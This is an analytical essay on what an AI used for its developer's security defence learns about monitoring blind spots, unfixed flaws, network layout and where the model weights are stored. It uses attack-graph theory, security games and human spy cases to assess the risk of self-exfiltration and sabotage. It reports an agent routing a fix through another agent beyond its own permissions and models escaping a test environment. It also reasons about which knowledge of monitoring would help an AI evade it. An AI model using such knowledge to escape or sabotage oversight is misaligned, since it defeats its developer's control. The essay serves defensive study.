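# What a Defensive AI Learns About Its Own Developer's Infrastructure

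## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own models to defend their computers. The models search the company's software for weaknesses, sort security alerts and help investigate suspected break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models this way. A model that defends a system also learns about it, which is a problem if the model is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals in conflict with what its developer intends. A misaligned model might use what it learned for *sabotage*, which is deliberate damage to the developer's systems, research or safeguards. Or it might copy its own *weights*, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the developer's control, which is called *exfiltration*. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

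How much the defensive work adds to this danger depends on *situational knowledge*, which is the information a model has about the particular systems around it, as opposed to general skill in security. A model can be excellent at hacking and have no situational knowledge.

### One alert

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a search function. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes an agent that runs on the company's Claude model and starts work when an alert fires. It reads the live systems' logs, traces the fault, writes up what went wrong and sometimes drafts the repair.

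Suppose an alert shows that an automated job's account has read far more files than usual from a storage system at three in the morning. The agent has to find out whether the cause is theft, a bug or a researcher in a hurry. It looks up the job and reads its code. It checks the access records to see who widened the account's permissions, and when. It lists the other machines the account can reach, in case an intruder has moved on to one of them. The cause turns out to be harmless. Somebody changed a setting, and the job began copying old files along with new ones. Without anyone intending it, the agent has also learned which machines connect to the storage system, that the account still has more permission than it needs, that one of the machines sends no logs to the central store, and that the files were saved versions of a model in training.

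### What a developer's infrastructure consists of

An AI developer has to keep its weights online in at least two places. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that customers' requests have to reach machines that hold the weights, and that researchers need the weights on other machines for training. The research machines form *clusters*, large groups of computers that share the work of training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company runs its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to machines. The same clusters hold the company's unpublished methods. OpenAI ranks unreleased weights as the most important thing there to protect.

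People and programs have accounts on these machines, and each account needs a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that grants access. Under the rule of *least privilege*, each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Jobs often run inside containers, which are closed-off workspaces that a machine creates for a single run. In the research environment that OpenAI used until the summer of 2026, an agent's container could include a command line, a browser and a way to install software. The software came from an internal copy of the public libraries, and some jobs could access web pages through a controlled cache. Some jobs had stricter rules than others.

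Limits on outbound traffic matter a great deal because stolen weights have to leave by some route. Clinton writes that Anthropic's coding agents work on remote machines that can contact only approved addresses. OpenAI had added further controls for unreleased weights by 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists approval by several people before anyone gets access, private network links, restrictions on outbound traffic, and undisclosed detection measures. OpenAI presumably keeps those measures secret because it thinks knowing them would help an attacker.

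Logs are running records of who did what on which machine. Large companies collect them in one central store, where software and people search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic also sends a record of every action its agents take to its central store.

### Three jobs, four kinds of knowledge

*Hardening* means finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone uses them. It usually starts with an inventory, because defenders can't check servers they have forgotten about. *Monitoring* means watching logs and alerts for signs of attack or misuse. *Incident response* means investigating, containing and repairing a suspected breach. In July 2026, for example, responders at OpenAI found that an intruder had administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage for study and revoked the credentials involved.

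The situational knowledge that these jobs can teach comes in four kinds:

- *Layout* is which machines, services and accounts exist and which can reach which. The agent in the example learned some when it listed the machines within the account's reach.
- *Unfixed weaknesses* are flaws that somebody has found and nobody has repaired yet. A hardening team keeps a backlog of them, and on any given day that backlog is a list of things that still work for an attacker.
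- *Blind spots* are activities that the monitoring does not record or does not flag. They can be large. Before its August 2026 reforms, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Some other jobs in which models used tools went without it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
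- The last kind is where the weights are and what protects them.

A single job seldom teaches an agent all four equally. An agent that hardens systems learns a lot about their layout and weaknesses. One that sorts alerts sees which events trigger them and can guess which don't, but it may never come across the weights.

### Knowledge, access and intent

An agent can know that a storage account holds model weights without being able to open it, because opening it takes a credential with the right permissions. Anthropic's alert agent can only write new documents, post in company channels and read the logs of live systems, so it cannot install a repair even if it fully understands the fault.

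Knowledge and access can overlap. A password carelessly left in a log file is both. An agent can also get access through other agents. After a model upgrade, the alert agent at Anthropic messaged a second agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix, and the request got as far as a human reviewer. Clinton concluded that when a company decides what an agent can do, it has to consider which other agents that agent can talk to.

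Intent is separate from both knowledge and access. A model could have the knowledge and access to do harm and never want to misuse either, as is normal for a trustworthy system administrator. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an agent into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage it could then do. Intent belongs to the first part, and knowledge and access belong to the second. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have lowered the chance while the possible damage keeps growing. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants such access routinely.

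### Where the knowledge sits

"The AI knows where the logging stops" could mean that every copy of a model permanently has this information, or that one copy had it for forty minutes. The fact that the machine in the example sends no logs can be stored in four places.

The fact could be in the weights, but only if the developer later trains the model on material that contains it, such as internal code or transcripts of old investigations. Reading log files does not change the weights. After that training, every *instance*, or running copy, may be able to recall the fact, including copies that have no security job, and the developer has no simple way to remove it. If the weights escape, the fact goes with them. It may also become outdated, since someone could repair the logging next week without changing the weights. The model may not be able to recall such a small detail at all.

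The working context is the text available to one instance during a task: its instructions, the files it has opened, and its steps so far. The instance that investigated the alert has the fact word for word in its context. Other instances do not, and the context is lost when the task ends unless someone saves a transcript. Contexts are also small for this kind of work. The internet company Cloudflare reports that a general coding agent fills its context after covering a small fraction of a real codebase, then loses information when the software condenses what it has read.

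Cloudflare's remedy is storage that outlives any one agent, so that hundreds of separate investigations can build on each other. This is *persistent memory*, which means notes, files or databases that later instances can read. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a version of it. Each run gets a fresh environment, which the system deletes afterwards with everything in it, but agents also record what they learn in shared files named SECURITY.md so that later runs need not start over. Memory can also form without anyone planning it. Before and during the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, agents left notes for one another on an internal software server.

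Finally, the fact can stay in a system that the model queries. An agent with permission to search the log store doesn't need to remember the silent machine, because it can search again. Searching gives the agent current information, and access to far more of it than any context could hold, but the developer can withdraw the permission, and each search can leave a record. Anthropic's tool for reviewing new projects works this way, using an index of company policies, past decisions and related systems.

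These differences determine what a developer could do if it stopped trusting a model. It could delete a file or revoke a permission in a minute, but it would have to retrain or retire the weights.

### Who raised the issue

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came close to this question in 2022, when he asked what an AI company should do if it were on the verge of building extremely powerful systems. Among other things, he recommended that it prioritize internal security, both to stop thieves from taking the weights and to contain its own models while it could not yet be sure they were aligned. He added in a parenthesis that the company would probably have to use more AI for security as AI advanced. For a later stage, when the company has models it can trust, he proposed that they find and patch weaknesses and raise alerts about dangerous AI. The parenthesis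 is awkward because it concerns the earlier stage, when the company would be relying on AI for security before knowing whether that AI is aligned.

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that the key question about misalignment risk is whether a model could escape by stealing its own weights. A developer can restrict or delete a model that runs on its own servers, but usually not a copy that runs elsewhere. Because copies are easy to make and hard to find, the loss of control is probably permanent. Leike saw at least three ways a model could get its weights out: persuading an employee to take them, tricking an employee into taking them, or finding and exploiting weaknesses in the infrastructure that runs it. He also wrote that a model with this ability would not necessarily choose to use it.

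The essay does not discuss defensive jobs, but a hardening job consists of searching for weaknesses in the infrastructure that runs the model. Leike recommended that developers test whether their models can find bugs in the software that secures their real servers, and a model that passed such a test would have found real bugs. However, he also listed highly developed situational awareness among the abilities that matter little for self-exfiltration. He thought a model has to know that it is a language model running on a certain kind of software, but need not know "what else is going on at the lab". This remark concerns general awareness, and an exploit still has to fit a particular server, so we can conclude little from it about the value of a network map. It is still a good reason not to treat everything an insider knows as dangerous.

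In 2024 OpenAI included using AI for cyber defence among six planned security measures, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Later writers borrowed the term *insider threat* from human security, where it means someone with legitimate access who misuses it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could become an insider threat, for instance by trying to exfiltrate itself. According to Clinton, Anthropic's security team already treats its agents as a new type of insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave.

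### The worry as five claims

None of these texts sets out the whole argument that defensive work could lead to escape or sabotage. The argument depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. *The job requires the knowledge.* If it does not, the developer can hand over the work and keep back the map. This could be true of layout and false of the weights: an agent can explain most alerts without learning where the weights are.

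2. *The knowledge outlasts the task.* If it vanishes with the working context, only the instance on the job can misuse it, and only while the job lasts. That would shrink the danger a good deal without removing it, since an incident may give an agent hours to act.

3. *The knowledge helps an attack.* It might save time, or spare the attacker the clumsy exploration that sets off alarms. It might also be worth very little to a model skilled enough to find its own way.

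4. *The model could not have got it as cheaply otherwise*, where the cost includes the risk of detection. This is easy to overlook. Clinton puts Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges at about 80%, so Claude works on much of the company's software with no security job at all. If ordinary coding teaches a model most of the layout, then taking it off security work protects little and costs the company a defender.

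5. *Existing barriers do not make the knowledge useless.* OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, writes that the company is designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once before anything catastrophic could happen. A control that needs two people's approval may hold against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. But one agent that has studied every control, and knows which of them are weak this week, is something the controls have in common, and they may be less independent of each other than they look on paper.

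## What security theory says a defender must know

The argument for worry assumes that defensive work requires situational knowledge. Security researchers studied a version of this idea long before AIs did this work. A company with thousands of flaws can't fix them all at once, so its defenders have to work out which ones matter, which requires knowing how the flaws connect.

### Attack graphs

Suppose a web server has a flaw that lets an outsider take it over. A file server behind it has its own flaw, which outsiders cannot reach but the web server can. A tool that checks machines one at a time will report both flaws but not that an outsider could combine them to get the files. An *attack graph* is a diagram of the steps by which an intruder could move from one system to the next towards a target.

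Red teams, the specialists who attack a network at its owner's request, used to draw these graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred points. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reprints the 2002 paper in which Oleg Sheyner and colleagues automated the job. Their program needs a description of the network: which machines can reach which, what software they run, what flaws they have and which links the alarm system monitors. It also needs an outcome that must never happen, such as an intruder becoming administrator of the database machine. The program works backwards from that outcome and keeps every situation that could lead to it.

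Sheyner and colleagues prove that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning that it contains every attack possible in the model, and succinct, meaning that it leaves out any situation from which the intruder cannot reach the goal. Both properties would save an attacker as much time as they save the defender.

The test network had two machines behind a firewall. An alarm system monitored traffic between these machines and the internet, but nothing monitored the link between the two. The researchers gave each type of attack a chance of detection, and the program computed the intruder's best plan, which was to break into the first machine and attack the database machine from there. Only the initial break-in crossed a monitored link, where the chance of detection was 0.8, so the intruder succeeded unnoticed with probability 0.2. A new sensor on the link between the machines cut this to 0.025,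 while a sensor on the database machine cut it only to 0.16.

The detection chances were arbitrary, so the exact results mean little. But the comparison shows that a defender had to know two things to identify the link as the best place for a sensor: that the link was unmonitored and that the best attack ran through it. Until someone installs the sensor, whoever recommended it knows about a blind spot and what an intruder could do with it.

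### Three routes to one target

A smaller graph is enough to show how much a defender needs to know for different jobs. An intruder at S wants to reach T. Between them are four machines, A, B, C and D, and seven steps are possible: S→A, S→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, C→T and D→T. They make three routes:

- S→A→C→T
- S→B→C→T
- S→B→D→T

C is on two of the three routes, so it looks like the urgent repair. An agent told to fix C can read C's software, find the flaw and write a patch without knowing that D exists, but the route through D stays open.

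No single step is on all three routes, so a defender must remove at least two steps to cut them all. Removing C→T and D→T is enough, as is removing S→A and S→B. Five of the 21 possible pairs work. An agent that finds one of these five by comparing routes must represent every route, and therefore every machine in the graph.

Two shortcuts weaken the argument a little. An agent that knows only that C and D are the last machines before T can block both without learning anything about A or B. But if T is where the developer stores its model weights, this agent has learned where the weights are and which machines can reach them. An agent could also block every step out of S without learning anything about the interior. That suits a company whose attackers are all outside. If the attacker might be the company's own model, S is wherever that model already runs, and blocking every step out of S would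 leave the model unable to do most jobs. An agent that takes either shortcut still doesn't know that two is the fewest removals possible. To be sure, it must find two routes with no step in common. The only such pair here is S→A→C→T and S→B→D→T, which passes through all four machines.

Real networks are harder because one flaw often makes several steps possible, so a single patch removes them all. Sheyner and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set of attacks to prevent in such cases is *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing settle for approximate answers. Checking a proposed plan is much quicker. The program deletes the steps that the plan would prevent and looks for any remaining route to T. But this general check also runs over the whole graph, so an agent that only reviews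 repair plans may need the graph as much as the agent that writes them.

### One machine or the whole company

The graphs grow quickly. When Sheyner and colleagues added two machines, four types of attack and some further flaws and firewall settings to their small network, the graph reached 5,948 points and 68,364 steps and took two hours to build. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a much faster method, which assumes that gaining access to one machine never makes it harder for an intruder to attack another. The program can then ignore the order of the steps and accumulate facts about what the intruder could control. It analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds.

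MulVAL needs six inputs:

- the known flaws on each machine
- the software and services that each machine runs, and their settings
- the rules of the routers and firewalls
- the users and their accounts
- general rules about how all these interact
- a policy that states who may access which data, and where the data is

These inputs cover three of the four kinds of situational knowledge: layout, unfixed weaknesses and the location of what the company wants to protect. They leave out the fourth, blind spots, because MulVAL does not model detection. A defender who also wanted to know which attacks would go unnoticed, as Sheyner and colleagues did, would need all four.

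MulVAL also divides the work between a scanner on each machine, which reports on that machine alone, and a central program that combines the reports. Repairing a component is like the scanner's job because it requires only local knowledge of the component's code, its settings and perhaps the programs that depend on it. Ranking repairs across a company is like the central program's job and requires the map. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI uses its models both to find flaws in code, which can be local work, and to detect suspicious network activity, which is hard to recognise without knowing what normally connects to what.

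The map does not have to be large. For the 2,000 simulated machines, MulVAL's input came to about 18,400 lines, far less than the source code of one big program. Ou and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to treat groups of identical machines as one, which could reduce a network of 12,000 machines to a dozen kinds. The simulated machines were much alike, so a real company's network would need a longer description. Still, a usable map might well fit in an agent's working context, even if its employer's whole codebase never could.

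However, something other than the agent could hold the map. MulVAL is an ordinary program with 393 lines of rules about how attacks work and no goals that could conflict with anyone's. A developer could let such a program rank the repairs and hand them to a model one machine at a time. But the program finds only the routes that its rules cover. In 2005 it had no rules for flaws that leak or alter data without giving the intruder control, and it could handle 84% of the flaws listed for one version of Linux. A capable model that sees everything may notice a route that no rule describes, which is a large part of the reason to use one. The theory therefore supports only the narrower claim that somebody or something must have the map to rank repairs, and that keeping it from the AI makes the AI somewhat less useful.

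### What stays useful after the repair

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on a real network with seven hundred users. The shared workstations had four known flaws. One was in an image library, and the administrators patched it because an outsider could exploit it to reach users' files. The other three were in the core of the operating system, and only someone who could already run programs on the machine could exploit them. Fixing them meant rebooting machines that typically ran for months without a restart. The administrators trusted everyone with access, so MulVAL's analysis supported leaving these three unpatched.

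After the patch, anyone who had learned of all four flaws could no longer use the first, but could use the other three for as long as they went unpatched. A flaw that a company knows about and decides to live with is an *accepted risk*, and knowledge of it can stay useful much longer than knowledge of a bug that is due to be fixed. These administrators could accept the flaws because everyone who used the machines was trustworthy. An AI agent that runs commands on such a machine is in the same position as a user with an account, so it could use the flaws that the company dismissed because "only insiders could use them." If nobody knows whether the agent is aligned, the company's reason for accepting those flaws no longer holds.

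Knowing a network's layout is useful to an attacker even after the company repairs every known flaw. MulVAL has a what-if mode that assumes a flaw in some program and computes where an intruder could get with it. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing all the hypothetical flaws one at a time takes 12 seconds in total, and testing every pair takes 273 seconds. Ou and colleagues meant this for administrators who want to know whether their network would withstand newly announced flaws. An attacker with the same map could prepare in the same way, and when a real flaw became public would already know which machines it opens and what can be reached from them. The map goes out of date as the company moves services and rewrites firewall rules, but patching one machine hardly changes it.

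The attack graph is thus equally informative to attackers and defenders. OpenAI makes a similar point about skill in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), writing that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". It reports that its models' success rate in capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI concludes that it needs several layers of safeguards because it cannot depend on any single one, such as restricting knowledge.

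OpenAI's remark is about the general skill it offers to customers. A developer can separate defence from offence more easily in situational knowledge, though people sometimes apply the remark to both. A model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and it would be hard to remove one ability and keep the other. But a model can repair C without a map that includes D.

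### The case for open design

According to an old argument, none of this knowledge should matter. If a system is safe even against someone who knows exactly how it works, a defensive AI can learn all about it without becoming more dangerous.

The idea comes from military ciphers. In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, codebooks and devices. The key still had to be secret, but the correspondents could change it whenever they liked.

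His reason was that if too many people carry a system that has to stay secret, any battle in which one of them takes part could expose it. He saw no need to doubt the honesty of junior staff. Secrecy also limited who could use the system, since in practice only commanders-in-chief could have it. Both points apply to defensive AI. A developer may run thousands of instances that read the same network map, and any of them could leak it through a careless note or a saved transcript without being misaligned. And a developer whose safety depends on keeping the map secret has to keep most of its agents away from defensive work that needs it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, argues that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. The layout of a data centre is much harder to replace than a password.

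In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* extended the idea from ciphers to computers. Under *open design*, one of the paper's eight design principles, protection should depend on who holds the keys or passwords and never on the attacker's ignorance of the mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without the review itself endangering it. A defensive AI is one such reviewer. If a sound storage system releases model weights only to someone with a key, an AI without the key can study every line of the system's code and be no closer to getting the weights.

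The principle of least privilege, which developers now apply to AI agents, took its familiar form in the same list. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone suspects misuse. They gave the military's "need-to-know" rule as an example, so from early on the principle covered what people may learn as well as what they may do. Another principle on the list, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access.

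Saltzer and Schroeder did not think the computers of their time met these standards. They reported that every penetration test of a large general-purpose system had succeeded. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and the principles were a way to reduce their number. They called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules. They also allowed that some protection might come from outside the computer, such as from "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences".

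### Where ignorance still protects

An unfixed flaw is the clearest exception to open design. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an attacker often cannot defeat a good mechanism by trying every possibility, and must instead wait for a hardware failure or search for an implementation error. Nobody can predict how long that search will take, but an attacker with the company's backlog of unfixed flaws can skip it. Under open design, the remedy is to fix the flaw, but a fix may take weeks, and the company has decided not to fix the flaws it has accepted as risks.

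Monitoring is an exception for a different reason. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) examines when secrecy helps a defender by comparing a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but everyone who hears about it will walk around it. Secrecy therefore doesn't last long for anything attackers can test repeatedly, such as a firewall or a popular program. A hidden camera stays secret longer because a thief can walk past it many times without learning that it is there. Swire concluded that better security alone probably cannot justify publishing a surveillance system's design. OpenAI's choice to keep its detection measures secret fits this view.

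Swire assumed that attackers learn by attacking. An agent that sorts security alerts learns where the cameras point by doing its job, without making any suspicious attempt that someone could notice. Swire's remedy for pits is to fill in some old ones and dig new ones between attacks, so that every intruder is in effect a first-time intruder. This works if the agent's information is old, but not if the agent helps to maintain the pits.

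Monitoring methods differ in how much they depend on secrecy. If all outbound traffic has to pass through one gateway that records everything, an intruder gains little from knowing about the gateway. For this to work, somebody still has to read the record, and the intruder must be unable to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording a theft could replace preventing it, because a clever attacker may be able to erase the evidence.

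Swire's later paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that disclosure benefits defenders more when many outsiders use the system, when there is no way to inform only the friendly defenders, and when no chain of command can ensure that defences are installed. An AI developer's internal network seems to be the opposite in all three respects, so secrecy is the better choice under this model. But the model assumes that the developer knows which defenders are friendly, and the developer doesn't know this about a defensive AI whose alignment is uncertain.

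A *honeypot* is a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Experiments suggest that decoys work even on attackers who know a defender is using them, a finding for which *Honeyquest* (2024) cites research including the Tularosa study. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes that study, in which professional red-team hackers spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network that were identical except that only some had decoys. In each condition, the experimenters told some participants that there might be deception and told the others nothing. Both the decoys and the warning hindered progress towards real targets. Participants who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

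These attackers knew that decoys might exist, but not which machines were decoys. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) reports an experiment in which attackers attempted more exploits on honeypots, and copied more data from them, when the honeypots were disguised than when they had default settings. The effect depends on the attacker mistaking a fake machine for a real one, and a defender with the list of honeypots cannot make that mistake. How much protection is lost is uncertain, since *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) calls the real-world performance of decoys against human attackers questionable.

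Open design protects a developer well where access depends on keys that the agent does not hold, but much less where a safeguard relies on the attacker not knowing something. To find out how much its defensive AI could do with what it learns, a developer would have to check whether each safeguard would still work against someone who had read about it.

### A policy and today's choice

Someone can know that a network has decoys without knowing which machines are decoys. Similarly, they can know how a company chooses what to monitor without knowing what it is monitoring now. *Security games*, a branch of game theory, quantify the difference.

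In a security game, a defender has too few guards for all the targets and assigns them partly at random. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program based on such games to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one to assign marshals to flights. The usual version assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know the policy, meaning how often each target has a guard, but doesn't know where the guards are on a given day.

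Suppose one inspector can guard either X, which is worth 6 to an attacker, or Y, which is worth 3. Attacking the guarded target yields 0. If the inspector guards X with probability *p*, then an attack on X yields 6(1 − *p*) on average and an attack on Y yields 3*p*. The attacker will choose the target with the higher average, so the inspector does best by making the two averages equal. That happens when *p* is two-thirds, and either attack then yields 2 on average.

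An attacker can expect 2 from either target, whether or not they know this policy, so the inspector loses nothing by publishing it. An attacker who also sees each day's choice averages 4, because they can take Y for 3 on the two days out of three when the inspector is at X, and X for 6 on the remaining day. If the inspector discovers that the attacker can see the daily choice, the best response is to always guard X, which limits the attacker to 3.

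This fits a more general result. In a *zero-sum* game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, the defender's best policy is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) extends this result to many games that are not zero-sum, including the kind that the Los Angeles program solves. In these games, under one condition about how the defender can schedule guards, the policy that is best against an attacker who has studied it is also a best response to one who hasn't.

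Even a partial leak can do damage. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) names insiders as one possible source of leaks and works through a case with four targets and two guards. With no leak, the defender's average result is 0. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard today. If the defender always assigns the guards in fixed pairs, either to targets 1 and 2 or to targets 3 and 4, the attacker can work out where both guards are, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. The best redesign keeps one guard at target 1 every day and moves the other at random among the remaining targets. The attacker then learns nothing new by looking at target 1, and the average rises to −1/3.

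An AI developer that knows which part of its monitoring an agent can see could likewise keep that part constant and vary the rest. Xu and colleagues found that computing the best plan is hard in general but manageable when only a few targets can leak.

The inspector example implies that a defensive AI that helps design a monitoring policy learns less that is useful to an attacker than one that sees the policy's live state. An agent might recommend that human reviewers read a random tenth of all agents' transcripts, and more of those from agents near the weights. It would know the odds, but not whether anyone would read its own transcript that day, which an agent managing the reviewers' queue would know. Sorting alerts is closer to managing the queue, because the agent sees which alerts are open and which ones a human is already investigating.

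The conclusion holds only for policies that involve chance, and a lot of monitoring doesn't. A machine that sends no logs today will probably send none tomorrow, so an agent that reads the logging policy also knows the live state. The conclusion also assumes that the odds are well chosen. If the inspector in the example flipped a fair coin, an attacker who knew this would always attack X and could expect 3, while one who picked a target at random could expect only 2.25. Real policies are seldom the exact solution to a game, so an attacker can usually gain something by studying them.

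Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's best policy more often depends on whether the attacker has seen it. A human burglar can usually be in only one place, but a model running as many instances might be able to strike several targets at once if the instances could coordinate.

Some attacks take long enough that the defender has a chance to interrupt them. Xu and colleagues assume that an attack is instantaneous. In other theoretical models, an attack takes time, so even an attacker who can see every guard may not finish before one arrives. Copying a large set of weights through a restricted connection would be slow, so an AI that started while nobody was watching would still have to finish before somebody looked. Deleting a file or switching off a safeguard, however, can take a single command. A live view of the monitoring would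 therefore probably help an AI more with sabotage than with exfiltration.

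## Human security staff who misused what they knew

Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spent most of his career in counterintelligence, the bureau's work of finding and obstructing foreign spies in the United States. He also spied for Moscow, on and off, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and he could watch the bureau's monitoring for spies almost live. Cases like his are the nearest human precedent for a defensive AI that turns against its developer, and official inquiries have established in some detail what the insiders knew and how they used it.

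### Hanssen and the search for himself

Much of the public account of Hanssen's case comes from *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the unclassified summary of an inquiry by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Hanssen's jobs required him to know a great deal. In New York he managed the office's counterintelligence database. At headquarters he worked in the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he learned who the FBI's most valuable Soviet sources were. He betrayed dozens of sources, and the Soviets executed at least three of them.

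Taking this material required little inside knowledge. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, found that Hanssen usually collected it in the ordinary course of his work, from papers that crossed his desk and talks with colleagues. In his last period of spying, he got most of it from the FBI's database of case files. *The trick to security* (Route Fifty, 2002) reported the Commission's conclusion that he apparently didn't have administrator access to this database or hack into any files. Many agents didn't restrict their files. Hanssen said that any clerk could have found the same things.

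Hanssen's inside knowledge was more useful for avoiding arrest. During his first period of spying, he exposed a high-ranking Soviet officer who was secretly working for the United States, because he feared the man might be a threat to him. In 1985 he gave the KGB the names of three more Soviets recruited by US agencies and described them as risks to his own security. (A CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, gave the KGB the same names at about the same time.) Recruited Soviet officers were among the few sources who could reveal a spy inside the FBI, and Hanssen used the access his job gave him to identify them and get them removed.

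Hanssen also kept track of the FBI's search for a *mole*, an enemy spy inside a US agency, and gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet moles. He stopped spying in December 1991, just as the FBI and CIA were starting a new joint search that he knew about. In 1999, while browsing the case database, he came across the current investigation. The FBI was looking for him but wrongly suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen found out within a day. The FBI had meant to keep the investigation's documents out of the database, but staff had uploaded many of them by mistake, so Hanssen could follow the investigation without being on the team.

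To find out whether anyone suspected him, he regularly searched the database for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. This was a serious risk because he could hardly have given an innocent explanation for the searches. The database could record who searched for what, but this safeguard failed because the FBI reviewed those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and there was none. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone to investigate.

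Hanssen's technical reputation also gave him excuses. In 1992 he broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files, then grew nervous and reported the break-in as the discovery of a security flaw. Nobody questioned it. When technicians later found a password-breaking program on his machine, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. Someone whose job includes testing defences has even better excuses, because an attack and a test can look the same in a log.

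None of these defences caught him. In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified him as the mole. It lured him back to headquarters with a job involving computer security so that it could watch him, and arrested him in February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians. The Inspector General did not consider him a master spy. He had used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB and put its cash in a bank a block from headquarters, and he escaped detection mainly because the FBI's internal security was poor. We therefore can't tell from his case whether inside knowledge would have defeated effective monitoring.

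### Ames and the unchecked bags

Aldrich Ames became head of the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in 1983. He had to judge whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered any of them, so he needed to know who they were. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) reports that in April 1985, worried about debts, he sold the KGB a few names for $50,000. On June 13 he handed over documents that identified more than ten top-level sources. He later admitted that he did this partly to eliminate the people best placed to tell the CIA about him.

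Ames carried those documents, five to seven pounds of them, out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer checked what employees took out. It had started random checks in the late 1970s but soon dropped them as inconvenient. This was a blind spot in the sense used here, but Ames didn't need a counterintelligence job to learn about it, because anyone who left the building with a bag could have noticed.

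Ames's protective work helped him in other ways. He had permission to meet a Soviet diplomat whom the CIA hoped to recruit, and he used the meetings to deliver documents and collect cash. When a KGB colonel defected in August 1985 and began naming Soviet spies, Ames was one of the three officers who questioned the colonel, and he told the KGB everything he heard. After returning from a posting in Rome in 1989, Ames sought more such work by offering to set up a group that would review all of the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of compromise. The group would have given him a legitimate reason to see every case, but the CIA did not take up the offer.

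Reporting requirements and polygraph tests both repeatedly failed to expose Ames. He stopped filing reports on his meetings with the diplomat, and neither the CIA nor the FBI insisted on receiving them. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, although FBI examiners who later studied the 1986 charts saw signs of deception that the CIA had missed or never resolved.

Ames was caught through his finances. In 1989 a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. The inquiry stalled for long periods, partly because its only investigator had other work. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees with access to the betrayed cases and gave priority to 29 of them. The following year the team got Ames's bank records and found that many deposits matched the dates of his meetings with the diplomat. The FBI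 arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after his first sale.

Limits on how much he could deliver slowed Ames down, even though he knew exactly how they worked. In Rome he had handed over thick stacks of paper in person. Back in Washington he had to leave packages in hiding places, which could hold only so much, and he complained to the KGB that he could no longer simply hand over cables. In late 1993 he copied a large number of files onto disks, but the FBI arrested him before he could deliver them at his next meeting with the Russians. Limits on outbound traffic could slow down an AI in the same way.

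### Snowden and administrator access

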